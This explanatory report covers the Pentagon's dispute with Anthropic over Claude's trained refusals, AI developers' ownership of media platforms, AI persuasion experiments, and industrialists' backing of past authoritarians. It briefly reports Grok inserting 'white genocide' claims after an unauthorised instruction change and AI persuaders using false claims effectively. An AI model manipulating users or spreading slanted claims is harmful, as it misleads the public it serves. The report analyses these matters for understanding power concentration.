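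Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. On 3 March he made two formal designations under different laws.

More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, before they had their full effect, so nobody knows whether the forecast was right.

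### Two courts, two answers

In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the military had installed it. Lin also thought officials hadn't behaved as though they feared sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

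Lin's ruling covered one of the two designations. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law in Lin's case is about sabotage by an adversary, but the law behind the other designation covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, as The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

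The Pentagon's best argument is that testing today's Claude can't guarantee that its replacement will carry out a lawful order in the middle of a war. Katsas said at the May hearing that the AI the military would need in three months would be totally different from the AI it had, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Writing for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty about future models.

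That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. It's a much weaker reason to forbid contractors from using Claude in unrelated civilian work, as Hegseth first tried to do. At the hearing, Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called the department's action "a spectacular overreach."

Seventeen former national security officials also called the designation a pretext, because Hegseth had announced it four days before completing the formal determination. They told the court the designation would discourage AI companies from adding safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

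Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's ruling stands, but the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and from work its contractors do for it. The appeals court's ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using Claude.

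The dispute matters for the risk of a power grab because a head of state attempting one could use both mass surveillance and weapons that don't need soldiers. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, and the court record contains no sign that anyone was planning a power grab. But other AI companies have now seen that refusing can harm a company.

### Why was SpaceX harder to punish?

The government had few alternatives to SpaceX. Boeing's Starliner, the other American spacecraft meant to carry crews to the space station, had returned from its first crewed test in 2024 without its astronauts, and NASA would probably have needed years to replace SpaceX's Dragon. The Pentagon had more alternatives to Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers to choose from, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The Pentagon gave itself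 180 days to remove Claude.

Anthropic's position improved when it had a model its competitors couldn't match. In April it announced Mythos, which had strong hacking abilities, and senior White House officials were soon discussing with Amodei how to work together on it. News reports said the National Security Agency had started using it. The government's need for Mythos gave Anthropic access to the White House again but didn't persuade the Pentagon to lift the ban. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

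Even an indispensable company isn't completely safe, since the government might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to cooperate. Nobody has tested whether that law could force a lab to remove a model's restrictions. Private customers and investors can also help a company resist pressure. Anthropic's share sale in November went ahead while the Pentagon's ban was in force, so it could afford to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands. A company that depended on military contracts might have had to give in before any court ruled.

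The courts limited how far the government could punish Anthropic, but they can't restore the company's relationship with the government. Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, so Anthropic could win every remaining appeal and still not get its contract back.

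## What does owning social platforms and news media add to an AI developer's power?

Owning a social platform or news outlet can give an AI developer an audience for its products, text and video to train its models on, control over what people see, and some protection from hostile coverage. It also makes it easier for the developer to appeal to the public during a dispute with the government.

Training data is the easiest of these to get without owning a platform or news outlet. Google reportedly agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for its posts, and OpenAI's licence to use News Corp's articles was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. A developer can also reach an audience through another company's product, as OpenAI did when Apple built ChatGPT into the iPhone. But few owners would sell control over what their users see, or a promise not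 to criticise the buyer.

Using a newspaper or platform to promote a cause is lawful influence. The outlet would become part of a power grab if its owner used it to hide an illegitimate act or to convince officials and soldiers that resistance was pointless.

### Owners, partners and friends

Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022 and renamed it X. In March 2025 xAI acquired X in a share exchange that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. Both now belong to SpaceX, where Musk has voting control. xAI trains its Grok models on X's posts and offers the Grok chatbot to X's users. In June 2025 X changed its terms to bar outside developers from training models on its posts, so xAI has data that its competitors can't legally get from X.

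Common ownership also lets a few people change both the feed and the chatbot. In May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the change was crude, but a subtler one could have lasted much longer.

Meta has the same combination on a larger scale. It develops its own AI models and owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. More than three billion people use at least one of its apps every day. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta's shareholder votes, can change its rules quickly. In January 2025 he ended its fact-checking programme in the United States.

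The Ellison family's holdings are more loosely connected. Larry Ellison owns about 40% of Oracle, a cloud company that supplies OpenAI with computing capacity. Oracle owns 15% of the joint venture that took over TikTok's American business in January 2026. It also stores the users' data and oversees the security of the recommendation algorithm. Oracle can't run the venture alone, since two other investors have stakes of the same size and only one of the seven directors comes from Oracle.

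Larry Ellison's son David runs Paramount, which completed its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026 and renamed the combined company Skydance. Skydance owns both CBS News and CNN. *Paramount and Warner Bros are now one Hollywood giant* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) gives the price as $81 billion, while CBS News' *Paramount closes $110 billion deal to acquire Warner Bros. Discovery, creating Skydance* gives $110 billion, which includes debt. Larry Ellison had personally guaranteed $40.4 billion of the financing for an earlier version of the bid.

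OpenAI's partnership with Oracle is a contract for computing capacity, and it doesn't give OpenAI control of a television network. If Sam Altman wanted gentler coverage from CNN, he would have to persuade Larry Ellison, who would have to persuade his son, who would have to persuade CNN's editors, and any of them could refuse.

Friendship between owners is an even weaker tie. Larry Ellison put $1 billion into Musk's purchase of Twitter and used to sit on Tesla's board, so the two men could probably agree on a joint project quickly. But neither could make the other keep a promise to slant the news. Ellison's investment did give him part ownership of an AI lab, because Twitter's investors received shares in xAI when the companies merged.

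### Do owners change the coverage?

The best evidence that owners influence their outlets' coverage comes from American local television. In summer 2017 Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large owner of local stations, bought 14 more from a smaller company called Bonten. *Local news and national politics* (Martin and McCrain, 2019) analysed 7.4 million transcript segments from 743 stations. It compared the purchased stations with others in the same markets, before and after the sale, so that events affecting every station in a city would not be mistaken for effects of the new ownership.

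The stations Sinclair bought increased the share of their programming about national politics by about three percentage points, or 25%, and their language moved to the right compared with their local rivals. *Yes, Sinclair Broadcast Group does cut local news, increase national news*, a summary of the results, adds that local political coverage fell by roughly 10%. The stations lost very few viewers, so an owner can change the news and keep most of the audience. The study did not measure votes, however. *Media consolidation*, a later study of local television, found that some conglomerates' purchases changed local coverage in the opposite direction from others'.

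### Does slanted coverage change votes?

NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government during Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. The government took it over in 2001. In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) compared voting in places with and without a signal. They argue that, after allowing for observable differences between these places, reception depended largely on where transmitters happened to be. They estimate that NTV reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the main opposition parties' combined vote by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

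Fox News had a much smaller effect in the United States. Cable companies in neighbouring towns added the channel in different years, and by November 2000 it was available in 20% of towns. *The Fox News Effect*, by DellaVigna and Kaplan, compares how votes changed in 9,256 towns between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000. The Republican share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns where Fox News had arrived, which is 40 to 70 votes in a town with 10,000 voters. They found no such difference in earlier elections, before the channel existed, so the towns that got it weren't already becoming more Republican. An earlier draft of the paper found no effect, which suggests that an effect this small is hard to measure.

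DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News gained George W. Bush about 200,000 votes nationwide in the 2000 election. That was probably enough to decide it, because he won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. An effect of that size would not have changed the winner of most presidential elections.

Competition probably explains much of the contrast between these results. Russians who couldn't get NTV had no other independent national channel, while Americans without Fox News could watch several private networks. Fox News also had less effect in towns with more cable channels. Russia also had weak party loyalties, and the government party, Unity, was only a few months old.

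Despite NTV's support, Fatherland–All Russia came third in the election, behind Unity, after state-controlled television attacked it for months. An owner who strongly influences his own viewers may still lose if another broadcaster opposes him.

### What X's feed does to its users

Social platforms select posts for each user separately, which makes their influence harder to see. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users in summer 2023 to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. They paid the users to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks.

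Turning on X's feed algorithm moved people's views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. The share who thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable rose from about 20% to 25%. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects were small by the usual conventions, but that people have been using such feeds for years (*X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*).

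Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people kept seeing posts from conservative activists the algorithm had led them to follow. This may also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, in which researchers only turned the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes.

The algorithm also showed users 58% fewer posts from news organisations. A platform owner could use the feed to make a critical newspaper's articles rare without banning the newspaper.

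These results don't show that Musk designed the feed to help Trump. The experiment took place a year before he endorsed Trump, and an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm was already favouring right-wing posts in 2016, before he bought the company. The algorithm also favoured posts that attracted more likes and comments, so conservative activists may have been better at getting them. It didn't change which party people identified with. The main result depends on the roughly 1,200 participants who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment, and they may differ from typical users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

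### AI that argues with people

Owning a platform could become more valuable if AI systems can persuade people individually. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, first released in June) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In most of them, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again.

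The human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a non-political conversation, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

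AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it was only about as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

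Most of the persuasive effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

These experiments were very different from a social platform. The researchers paid people to have conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and each participant heard from only one side. Someone reading X can scroll past an argument within a second, and opponents can reply to it with their own AI. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the difficulty of reaching an audience may limit AI persuasion more than a lack of skill does.

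A platform owner could solve that last problem by putting a chatbot in front of the same people every day, though nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last. If both sides of a campaign used the same AI developer's models, the developer could also favour one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for. This would give it influence even over customers with equal access to its products.

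### Would it help in a power grab?

Naunihal Singh argues that military coups succeed when soldiers expect them to. If he is right, a media owner could help a coup by hiding resistance to it for a day or two, without changing anyone's political opinions. How much media owners sway elections is therefore not the best test of what they could add to a power grab.

Venezuela's private television channels came close to providing this help during Pedro Carmona's brief presidency in April 2002. They had supported the opposition to Hugo Chávez, and showed films and cartoons while his supporters filled the streets. Some executives said sending out reporters was too dangerous. People still learned of the protests by phone, by word of mouth and from foreign broadcasters. Chávez's supporters also got the state channel back on the air.

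A company that ran a country's main messaging app, social platform and chatbot could make that kind of news harder to spread. Meta comes closest to this in countries where most people rely on WhatsApp, but people there can still make phone calls and watch television. An owner who openly censored news of a national crisis would also alert many people that something was wrong.

### What limits an owner?

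Owners who use a news outlet for political ends can lose some of its audience. In October 2024 Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and owner of the *Washington Post*, stopped the newspaper from endorsing a presidential candidate, and more than 250,000 people reportedly cancelled their subscriptions within days. Sinclair's viewers mostly stayed, perhaps because a gradual change in local news is harder to notice than a cancelled endorsement. When people do leave, those who object most probably go first, which leaves the owner with fewer people to persuade but a friendlier audience to mobilise.

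Staff can resist too, if they are hard to replace. Musk laid off half of Twitter's workforce soon after he bought it, and the platform kept running. CNN depends more on well-known journalists. Before the merger, many of them feared that Bari Weiss, whom David Ellison had made editor-in-chief of CBS News, would take over CNN as well. The Week's *What is the future of CNN under Skydance?* reports that Anderson Cooper, CNN's most famous presenter, told colleagues he didn't want to work for her. Ellison promised CNN editorial freedom and kept its head, Mark Thompson. CinemaBlend's *I’ve Wondered If Bari Weiss’ CBS News Will Merge With CNN* reports that Ellison has since declined to rule out combining the CNN and CBS newsrooms.

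Regulators can delay or block a purchase. Paramount had to settle with 12 state attorneys general before it could complete the Warner Bros. deal, according to CBS News' *Paramount Skydance reaches antitrust deal with states over Warner Bros. Discovery purchase*. But antitrust cases are mainly about competition, and a network can be loyal to a president without breaking competition law.

The need for approval also gives the government power over owners. In July 2025 Paramount's previous management paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over a CBS interview with Kamala Harris. Later that month the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, approved David Ellison's takeover of Paramount. Paramount said the settlement had nothing to do with the approval. The Week quotes the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s prediction that CNN will now "look to stay in Trump's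 good graces". If that is right, owning a news network could make the Ellisons both more useful to a president and more dependent on him.

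## Did industrialists put the fascists in power?

Historians have argued since the 1930s about whether rich backers brought Benito Mussolini to power in Italy in 1922 and Adolf Hitler in Germany in 1933. In both countries, the head of state lawfully appointed the new leader to head a coalition, and he then used his office to destroy opponents who could have removed him. Businessmen could therefore have helped either before the appointment or in the months after it, while the dictatorship was still incomplete. In Germany, the evidence of large payments is much stronger for the months after the appointment.

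### Who paid for the Nazis?

As the Nazi vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, the party had to pay for uniforms, newspapers and rallies. Its opponents assumed the money came from big business. Ferguson and Voth, in *Betting on Hitler* (2008), describe how this became the usual view after the Nuremberg trials, where American judges convicted Friedrich Flick, Alfried Krupp and several executives of the chemical company IG Farben. But those convictions were mostly for slave labour and plunder, so they are weak evidence of who funded the party before 1933.

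The best-known confession is *I Paid Hitler* (1941), a memoir by the steel magnate Fritz Thyssen, who claimed to have given the Nazi Party a million marks altogether. Thyssen certainly backed Hitler early and openly, but the book is a poor source for exact sums because a ghostwriter put it together and published it while Thyssen was a prisoner in Germany and couldn't correct it.

Henry Turner, a Yale historian, challenged the usual view in *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985), based on years of work in company archives. He found that the party got most of its money from its own followers, who paid dues and bought tickets to hear Hitler speak. The Nazis financed the SA, their paramilitary force, "almost exclusively with their own resources and their own efforts", according to a passage that Meyers quotes in *Notes on German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler*. The party had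 800,000 members by 1931, so if the average member paid only one mark a month, dues alone would have brought in 9.6 million marks a year, far more than Thyssen claimed to have given in his lifetime.

Large companies gave most of their political money to Hitler's conservative rivals. Flick, for example, gave much less to the Nazis than to President Paul von Hindenburg's 1932 re-election campaign, whose main opponent was Hitler. When companies did pay Nazis, they often paid individuals such as Hermann Göring, and Turner thought they did so to protect themselves in case the party won. His book persuaded most historians. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books, whose own work Turner had criticised, ranked it among the best studies of Nazism in years.

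Turner's evidence doesn't show that industrialists supported democracy. In 1923 Hugo Stinnes, one of the richest men in Germany, said the country must find a dictator who spoke the language of the people. In 1932 many large employers supported Franz von Papen, a chancellor who governed by presidential decree because he had almost no support in parliament. Even if these employers gave Hitler nothing, their support for Papen helped weaken parliament, which might have kept Hitler out.

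The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The German Coal Industry and the Rise of Hitler* argues, against Turner's followers, that coal industrialists played a key part in financing the Nazis. It draws on archives that earlier researchers could use only selectively or not at all. New records may well add to the list of donors. But a coal owner's contempt for democracy doesn't show that he backed Hitler, since Papen also offered authoritarian government.

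### The Turner–Abraham dispute

In *The Collapse of the Weimar Republic* (1981), David Abraham, a young historian at Princeton, asked why no democratic coalition could hold together. He argued that heavy industry wanted lower wages and less welfare spending, exporters wanted open trade and could live with the unions, and large landowners wanted protection from imports. In his account, no government could satisfy enough of these groups at once, and by 1932 leading industrialists were ready to accept Hitler as a way out. His explanation didn't depend on industrialists having given Hitler much money.

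Turner and Gerald Feldman, a historian at Berkeley, checked Abraham's footnotes against the archives. They reported that he had misdated documents, attributed them to the wrong authors, and presented paraphrases as quotations. Abraham admitted many mistakes but denied inventing anything, and published a corrected edition in 1986. His defenders said that the argument survived the corrections and that his critics were really objecting to its Marxism. The critics answered that too many of the errors favoured his thesis. Abraham couldn't find another permanent post as a historian and became a law professor.

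Abraham's errors make him an unreliable guide to what particular industrialists wrote and wanted, which badly weakens the last step of his argument. But neither the errors nor Turner's findings about donations refute his claim that clashing economic interests made Germany hard to govern.

### When did the money arrive?

Few important industrialists helped Hitler before 1930. Emil Kirdorf, a retired coal magnate, joined the Nazi Party in 1927 but left about a year later because he disliked its anti-capitalist wing. Thyssen gave the party money and helped it borrow more for its Munich headquarters.

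In November 1932, soon after the Nazis had lost two million votes, about twenty businessmen and landowners petitioned Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor. The signers included Hjalmar Schacht, a former head of the central bank, and Thyssen, but very few other leaders of major industrial companies. Earlier that month, 339 public figures, including dozens of industrialists, had signed an appeal supporting Papen's government. In December, Hindenburg chose General Kurt von Schleicher as chancellor instead.

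Kurt von Schröder, a Cologne banker, had helped organise the petition, but he achieved more on 4 January 1933, when he lent his house to Papen and Hitler for a secret meeting. Papen wanted to return to government, and their talks led to the coalition that took office on 30 January. Schröder is probably the best example of a businessman who helped make Hitler chancellor. But Papen and Hindenburg made the decisions, and Papen could have met Hitler somewhere else.

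The largest documented payments came three weeks after Hitler's appointment. On 20 February about 25 industrialists and bankers gathered at Göring's official residence in Berlin. Hitler told them that private enterprise was incompatible with democracy. Göring said they would find it easier to contribute if they realised the election on 5 March would be the last for ten years, "probably even for the next 100 years". Schacht then set up a campaign fund of three million marks. IG Farben seems to have made the largest single contribution, 400,000 marks. Ferguson and Voth take these details mainly from the records of the Nuremberg trials.

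Hitler then headed a government with only two other Nazi ministers, and his coalition had no majority in parliament. During the campaign the government suspended civil liberties and cracked down on the Communists. The Nazis won 44% of the vote, enough for a majority with their Nationalist partners, and on 23 March parliament let the government make laws without it. The donors of 20 February gave too late to have made Hitler chancellor, but they helped pay for his move from chancellor to dictator, after Göring had told them roughly what to expect. It's hard to say how much the money mattered, because the government also controlled state radio and the Prussian police.

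### How investors valued a link to Hitler

Ferguson and Voth collected share prices for 751 companies on the Berlin stock exchange. They counted a company as connected to the Nazis if one of its executives or supervisory board members had given money to the party, Hitler or Göring, had signed the November petition, or had belonged to or financed one of two groups that advised the party on economic policy. German supervisory boards appoint and dismiss a company's executives, so their members had real power. By this definition, 115 companies were connected, and they made up more than half of the market by value.

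Between 10 January and 10 March 1933, shares in connected companies rose by about 7%, while the others hardly moved. The gap was about 8 percentage points after Ferguson and Voth allowed for size, dividends and Jewish ownership. It followed the news fairly closely:

- In the two months before 10 January, when Hitler's chances looked poor, the connected companies had no clear advantage.
- They gained about 2 points more than the others in the month to 10 February and 4.5 points more in the following month, which included the Reichstag fire and the election.
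- Between mid-March and mid-May they did no better than other companies.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the summer of 1932. The connected companies did better when Hitler seemed about to enter government, then lost about half of that gain when his talks with Hindenburg failed.

Hopes of rearmament alone don't explain these results, because the gap hardly changed when Ferguson and Voth controlled for whether a company was on the German army's list of potential arms suppliers. The gap was still 5.7 points under their strictest definition, which left out both the more disputed businessmen and the companies whose only link was the February meeting.

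Ferguson and Voth's study is mostly compatible with Turner's account. Turner asked who paid for Hitler's rise before 1933, while Ferguson and Voth's count of connected companies includes 23 whose only link was a meeting held after Hitler became chancellor. They also count a company that gave the Nazis a small sum as insurance the same as one that was fully committed. A banker who signed the petition and sat on ten boards could make all ten companies count as connected, even if the other directors disagreed with him.

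The share prices also can't show that companies put Hitler in power, because they measure what investors expected companies to gain once he was there. A company would benefit from having a friend in government even if that friend would have won without its help.

It is also not certain that the links caused the gains. Companies were more likely to have links if they were useful for rearmament or came from regions with a large Communist vote. To address this, Ferguson and Voth use the Communist vote to predict which companies had links, and they find a gap of about 10 points. This method works only if companies in Communist regions had no other reason to do well in early 1933. I doubt this, because the new government was destroying the Communist Party, and employers in those regions had the most to gain from that. The comparison of similar companies, which gives a gap of about 8 points, is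 more convincing.

Even a modest effect would have been very profitable. Ferguson and Voth attribute about 86 million marks of IG Farben's rise in market value to its Nazi connections, more than 200 times what the company gave in February. Their estimate applies the average for all connected companies to IG Farben, so its shareholders wouldn't necessarily have lost all 86 million if it had refused to give.

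### Landowners and the Italian squads

Rich backers probably mattered more to Mussolini's rise than to Hitler's. The Fascists won no seats in Italy's 1919 election, while the Socialists became the largest party. In the Po Valley, unions of farm labourers controlled hiring and could force landowners to employ more workers than they wanted. From late 1920, landowners gave Fascist squads money and trucks. The squads burned union offices and beat or killed organisers, often while the police looked on. By the end of 1921 the Fascist party had more than 200,000 members.

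Historians had long thought that fear of socialism helped the Fascists, but the economist Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors say on VoxEU that nobody had tested the link systematically. It is hard to test because bitter class conflict in a town could produce many Socialists and many Fascists without either causing the other. *War, Socialism and the Rise of Fascism* (Acemoglu, De Feo and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the number of local soldiers who died in the First World War, which affected Socialist support but had little to do with earlier local politics. The Socialists had opposed the war and did better in 1919 in places that lost more men. Before the war, those places hadn't differed noticeably from others in their politics or economies.

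Where war deaths raised the Socialist vote, the Fascists later opened more branches, committed more violence and won a larger share of the vote in 1924. Their extra votes came from other right-wing parties, not from the Socialists, which fits the idea that frightened conservatives united behind the Fascists. Acemoglu and colleagues found that veterans didn't consistently support the party and that nationalism was no stronger in these places, which makes it less likely that war deaths helped the Fascists by creating angry veterans or nationalists. The researchers also found evidence that landowners' associations and local elites played an important part.

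The 1924 vote is the weakest of the measures because Mussolini was already prime minister and his supporters intimidated voters. Local branches and squad violence are better evidence of how the movement grew before he took office, but they can't show how much of that growth came from landowners' money and how much would have happened without it.

Industrialists began supporting the Fascists later and more cautiously. In September 1920 more than 400,000 workers occupied factories, and the prime minister, Giovanni Giolitti, refused to send in troops. Many owners felt abandoned, and some began giving money to the Fascists. But leading industrialists hoped for a conservative government with Mussolini as a junior partner. Some of them pressed for his appointment as prime minister after the March on Rome began in October 1922. King Victor Emmanuel III decided the matter by refusing to declare martial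 law, although the army could probably have dispersed the marchers.

### What did the backers get?

Italian owners got quick rewards. Within weeks of taking office, Mussolini scrapped a law that would have made shareholders register their shares, which could have exposed them to tax. His government also dropped plans for land reform, and in 1926 it banned strikes. But later that year he began forcing up the value of the lira over exporters' objections, and industrialists couldn't stop him. During the Depression the state rescued the big banks and took over their large industrial shareholdings.

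The German government dissolved the unions on 2 May 1933, and most companies kept their property. Profits recovered strongly as the state rearmed. Many companies took over Jewish businesses at low prices, and some, including IG Farben at Auschwitz, used slave labour during the war. Yet *Corporations and the Nazi regime* (2021) quotes Hayes, a historian of German business, who writes that very few studies still find enthusiasm for Nazi economic policy among leading industrialists and bankers.

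Alfred Hugenberg, a media owner and leader of the Nationalists, gave Hitler the votes for a majority in March 1933 but lost his own political position within months. He resigned from the cabinet in June, and his party dissolved itself the next day. The regime gradually took over his newspapers and film company and paid him for them, so he kept his fortune but lost his influence. He had no way to enforce his bargain with Hitler, which is another example of the commitment problem.

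Historians disagree about how free the other owners were. Buchheim and Scherner (2006) argue in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* that companies still had "ample scope" to plan their own production and investment. Even for war-related projects, the state usually let companies choose among several kinds of contract. On this view, owners built arms factories mostly because they expected to make money.

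Hayes, in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, replies that the regime preferred incentives but made frightening examples of companies that resisted. In 1933 it forced Hugo Junkers, an aircraft manufacturer who had never backed the Nazis, to sign over most of his shares in his company by threatening him with a treason charge. In 1934 it made coal companies pay for a new synthetic fuel business. In 1937 it took iron ore fields from the steel industry for a state company named after Göring, who overcame the owners' opposition by threatening to prosecute them for economic sabotage.

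Earlier support for Hitler gave the steel companies little protection. Ernst Poensgen ran Vereinigte Stahlwerke, the huge steel company in which Thyssen was a major shareholder. A note of an October 1938 meeting, probably written by Poensgen, contains a warning that the state would expropriate the coal and steel companies if it found their performance disappointing.

Hayes also looks at projects that companies wanted and the state refused. In early 1939 Degussa, a chemical company, asked for permits and materials to build two factories that it considered essential to its future. The official responsible for the chemical industry held them up until 1942. The government also limited dividends and raised the tax on company profits from 20% in 1935 to 55% in 1942. Even a very profitable company could therefore be unable to pay out its money or invest it as it liked.

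Buchheim and Scherner answered Hayes in the German Historical Institute's *Bulletin 45 (Fall 2009)*, and he wrote a rejoinder in the same issue. In *Big Steel and World War II*, Schanetzky says that how much freedom companies had is still controversial, although he notes that recent studies find less coercion than historians often assumed. I think Hayes has the better argument about large companies in steel and chemicals, because in the Degussa case an official overruled the company's own plans before the war began. Hayes allows that Buchheim and Scherner's account may work better for smaller companies.

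Thyssen's support for Hitler didn't protect him when he changed his mind. He opposed the war, told Göring so, and fled to Switzerland with his family in September 1939. The regime confiscated his property and took away his citizenship. After Germany's victory in the west, French police arrested him and handed him over. He spent the rest of the war in a sanatorium and in concentration camps. In 1948 a German denazification court ordered him to give up 15% of his German property for having helped Hitler.

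## How did Russia's oligarchs lose power to a president they had backed?

Boris Berezovsky fell out of favour much faster than Fritz Thyssen had. He helped Vladimir Putin become president of Russia in March 2000 and was in exile by the end of the year. Russians called men like Berezovsky oligarchs, meaning businessmen rich enough to influence national politics, but they never governed as a group. Tompson (2005), in *Putin and the ‘Oligarchs’*, points out that they owed their fortunes mainly to the favour of officials, and rarely cooperated unless they all faced the same danger. They faced such a danger in 1996, and cooperated.

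### Loans for shares

In 1995 the Russian government was desperate for money, and parliament had banned it from selling its shares in oil companies. To get round the ban, the banker Vladimir Potanin proposed that businessmen lend the government money and manage its shares in large companies as security. If the government hadn't repaid a loan by September 1996, the lender could sell the shares and keep 30% of any profit. The government borrowed about $800 million against shares in 12 companies and repaid none of it. The lenders then sold the shares, usually to themselves.

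Potanin's own purchase of Norilsk Nickel, a huge Arctic metals producer, shows how this worked:

1. On 17 November 1995 his bank, Oneximbank, ran the auction for 38% of the company and won it with an offer to lend $170.1 million. The minimum was $170 million. The organisers disqualified a rival who had offered $355 million.
2. The deadline passed in September 1996 without repayment.
3. In 1997 the bank sold the stake to a company linked to Potanin. Figures from Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, imply a price of about $256 million, which was $86 million more than the loan. The bank kept $26 million of that profit and the government got $60 million.

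The government therefore received about $230 million altogether. The stake was worth $264 million at the October 1995 share price, so Potanin got a discount of about 13%.

Treisman agrees that the auctions looked corrupt but thinks their scale has been exaggerated. The shares made up at most a tenth of a very small stock market. Governments elsewhere typically sold shares in state companies at a discount of about 34%. The biggest discounts went to Soviet-era managers buying shares in the oil companies they already ran. At Lukoil and Surgutneftegaz these came to $542 million, compared with $185 million for Potanin, Berezovsky and Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who bought the oil company Yukos. The buyers also took a serious risk, since the Communists were likely to cancel the deals if they won the presidency.

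Share prices probably understate what these stakes were worth, though, because the stakes gave buyers a route to controlling the companies. Potanin's rival offered about a third more than market value for the Norilsk Nickel stake. But Treisman notes real doubts about whether some of the disqualified bidders had the cash.

### The alliance of 1996

The loans came before the presidential election of June 1996 and the sales came after it, so the lenders had good reason to want President Boris Yeltsin to win. Yegor Gaidar, a former prime minister, thought Yeltsin's Communist opponent, Gennady Zyuganov, might have been unbeatable without the scheme. Treisman doubts that it made that much difference, because businessmen had plenty of other reasons to fear the Communists. Vladimir Gusinsky, who owned the television channel NTV, won nothing in the auctions but still supported Yeltsin.

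Early that year several of these men met at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where Zyuganov was attracting a lot of attention. According to Green Left's *Who rules Russia?*, Berezovsky later said the heads of six business groups had agreed there to finance Yeltsin's campaign. They also persuaded Yeltsin to bring in Anatoly Chubais, who had run the privatisation programme, to help lead the campaign.

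They soon had doubts, and in April a group of leading businessmen publicly asked Yeltsin and the Communists to compromise. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that the businessmen might have seen an unpublished poll with Zyuganov ahead 30% to 10%. But Yeltsin narrowly led the first round and won the second by about 13 percentage points.

The bankers' money probably mattered less than they claimed. Tompson says the state funds diverted to the campaign were far larger than the bankers' contributions. The bankers may even have made a profit, because the government sold bonds cheaply to some of them.

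The case that television helped Yeltsin is stronger. All three main channels favoured him, and they kept his heart attack from voters shortly before the second round. The later study of NTV's effect on voters suggests that a national channel could move several per cent of the Russian vote, about the size of Yeltsin's first-round lead. But the government already controlled one of the other two channels and owned 51% of the third, ORT, which Berezovsky largely ran. The oligarchs' distinctive contributions were therefore Gusinsky's NTV and their part in choosing Chubais.

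Yeltsin also campaigned energetically and had the state's resources behind him. Experts at a conference held by Harvard's Belfer Center expected him to win despite the polls. The alliance may have helped save him, but nobody can show that he would have lost without it.

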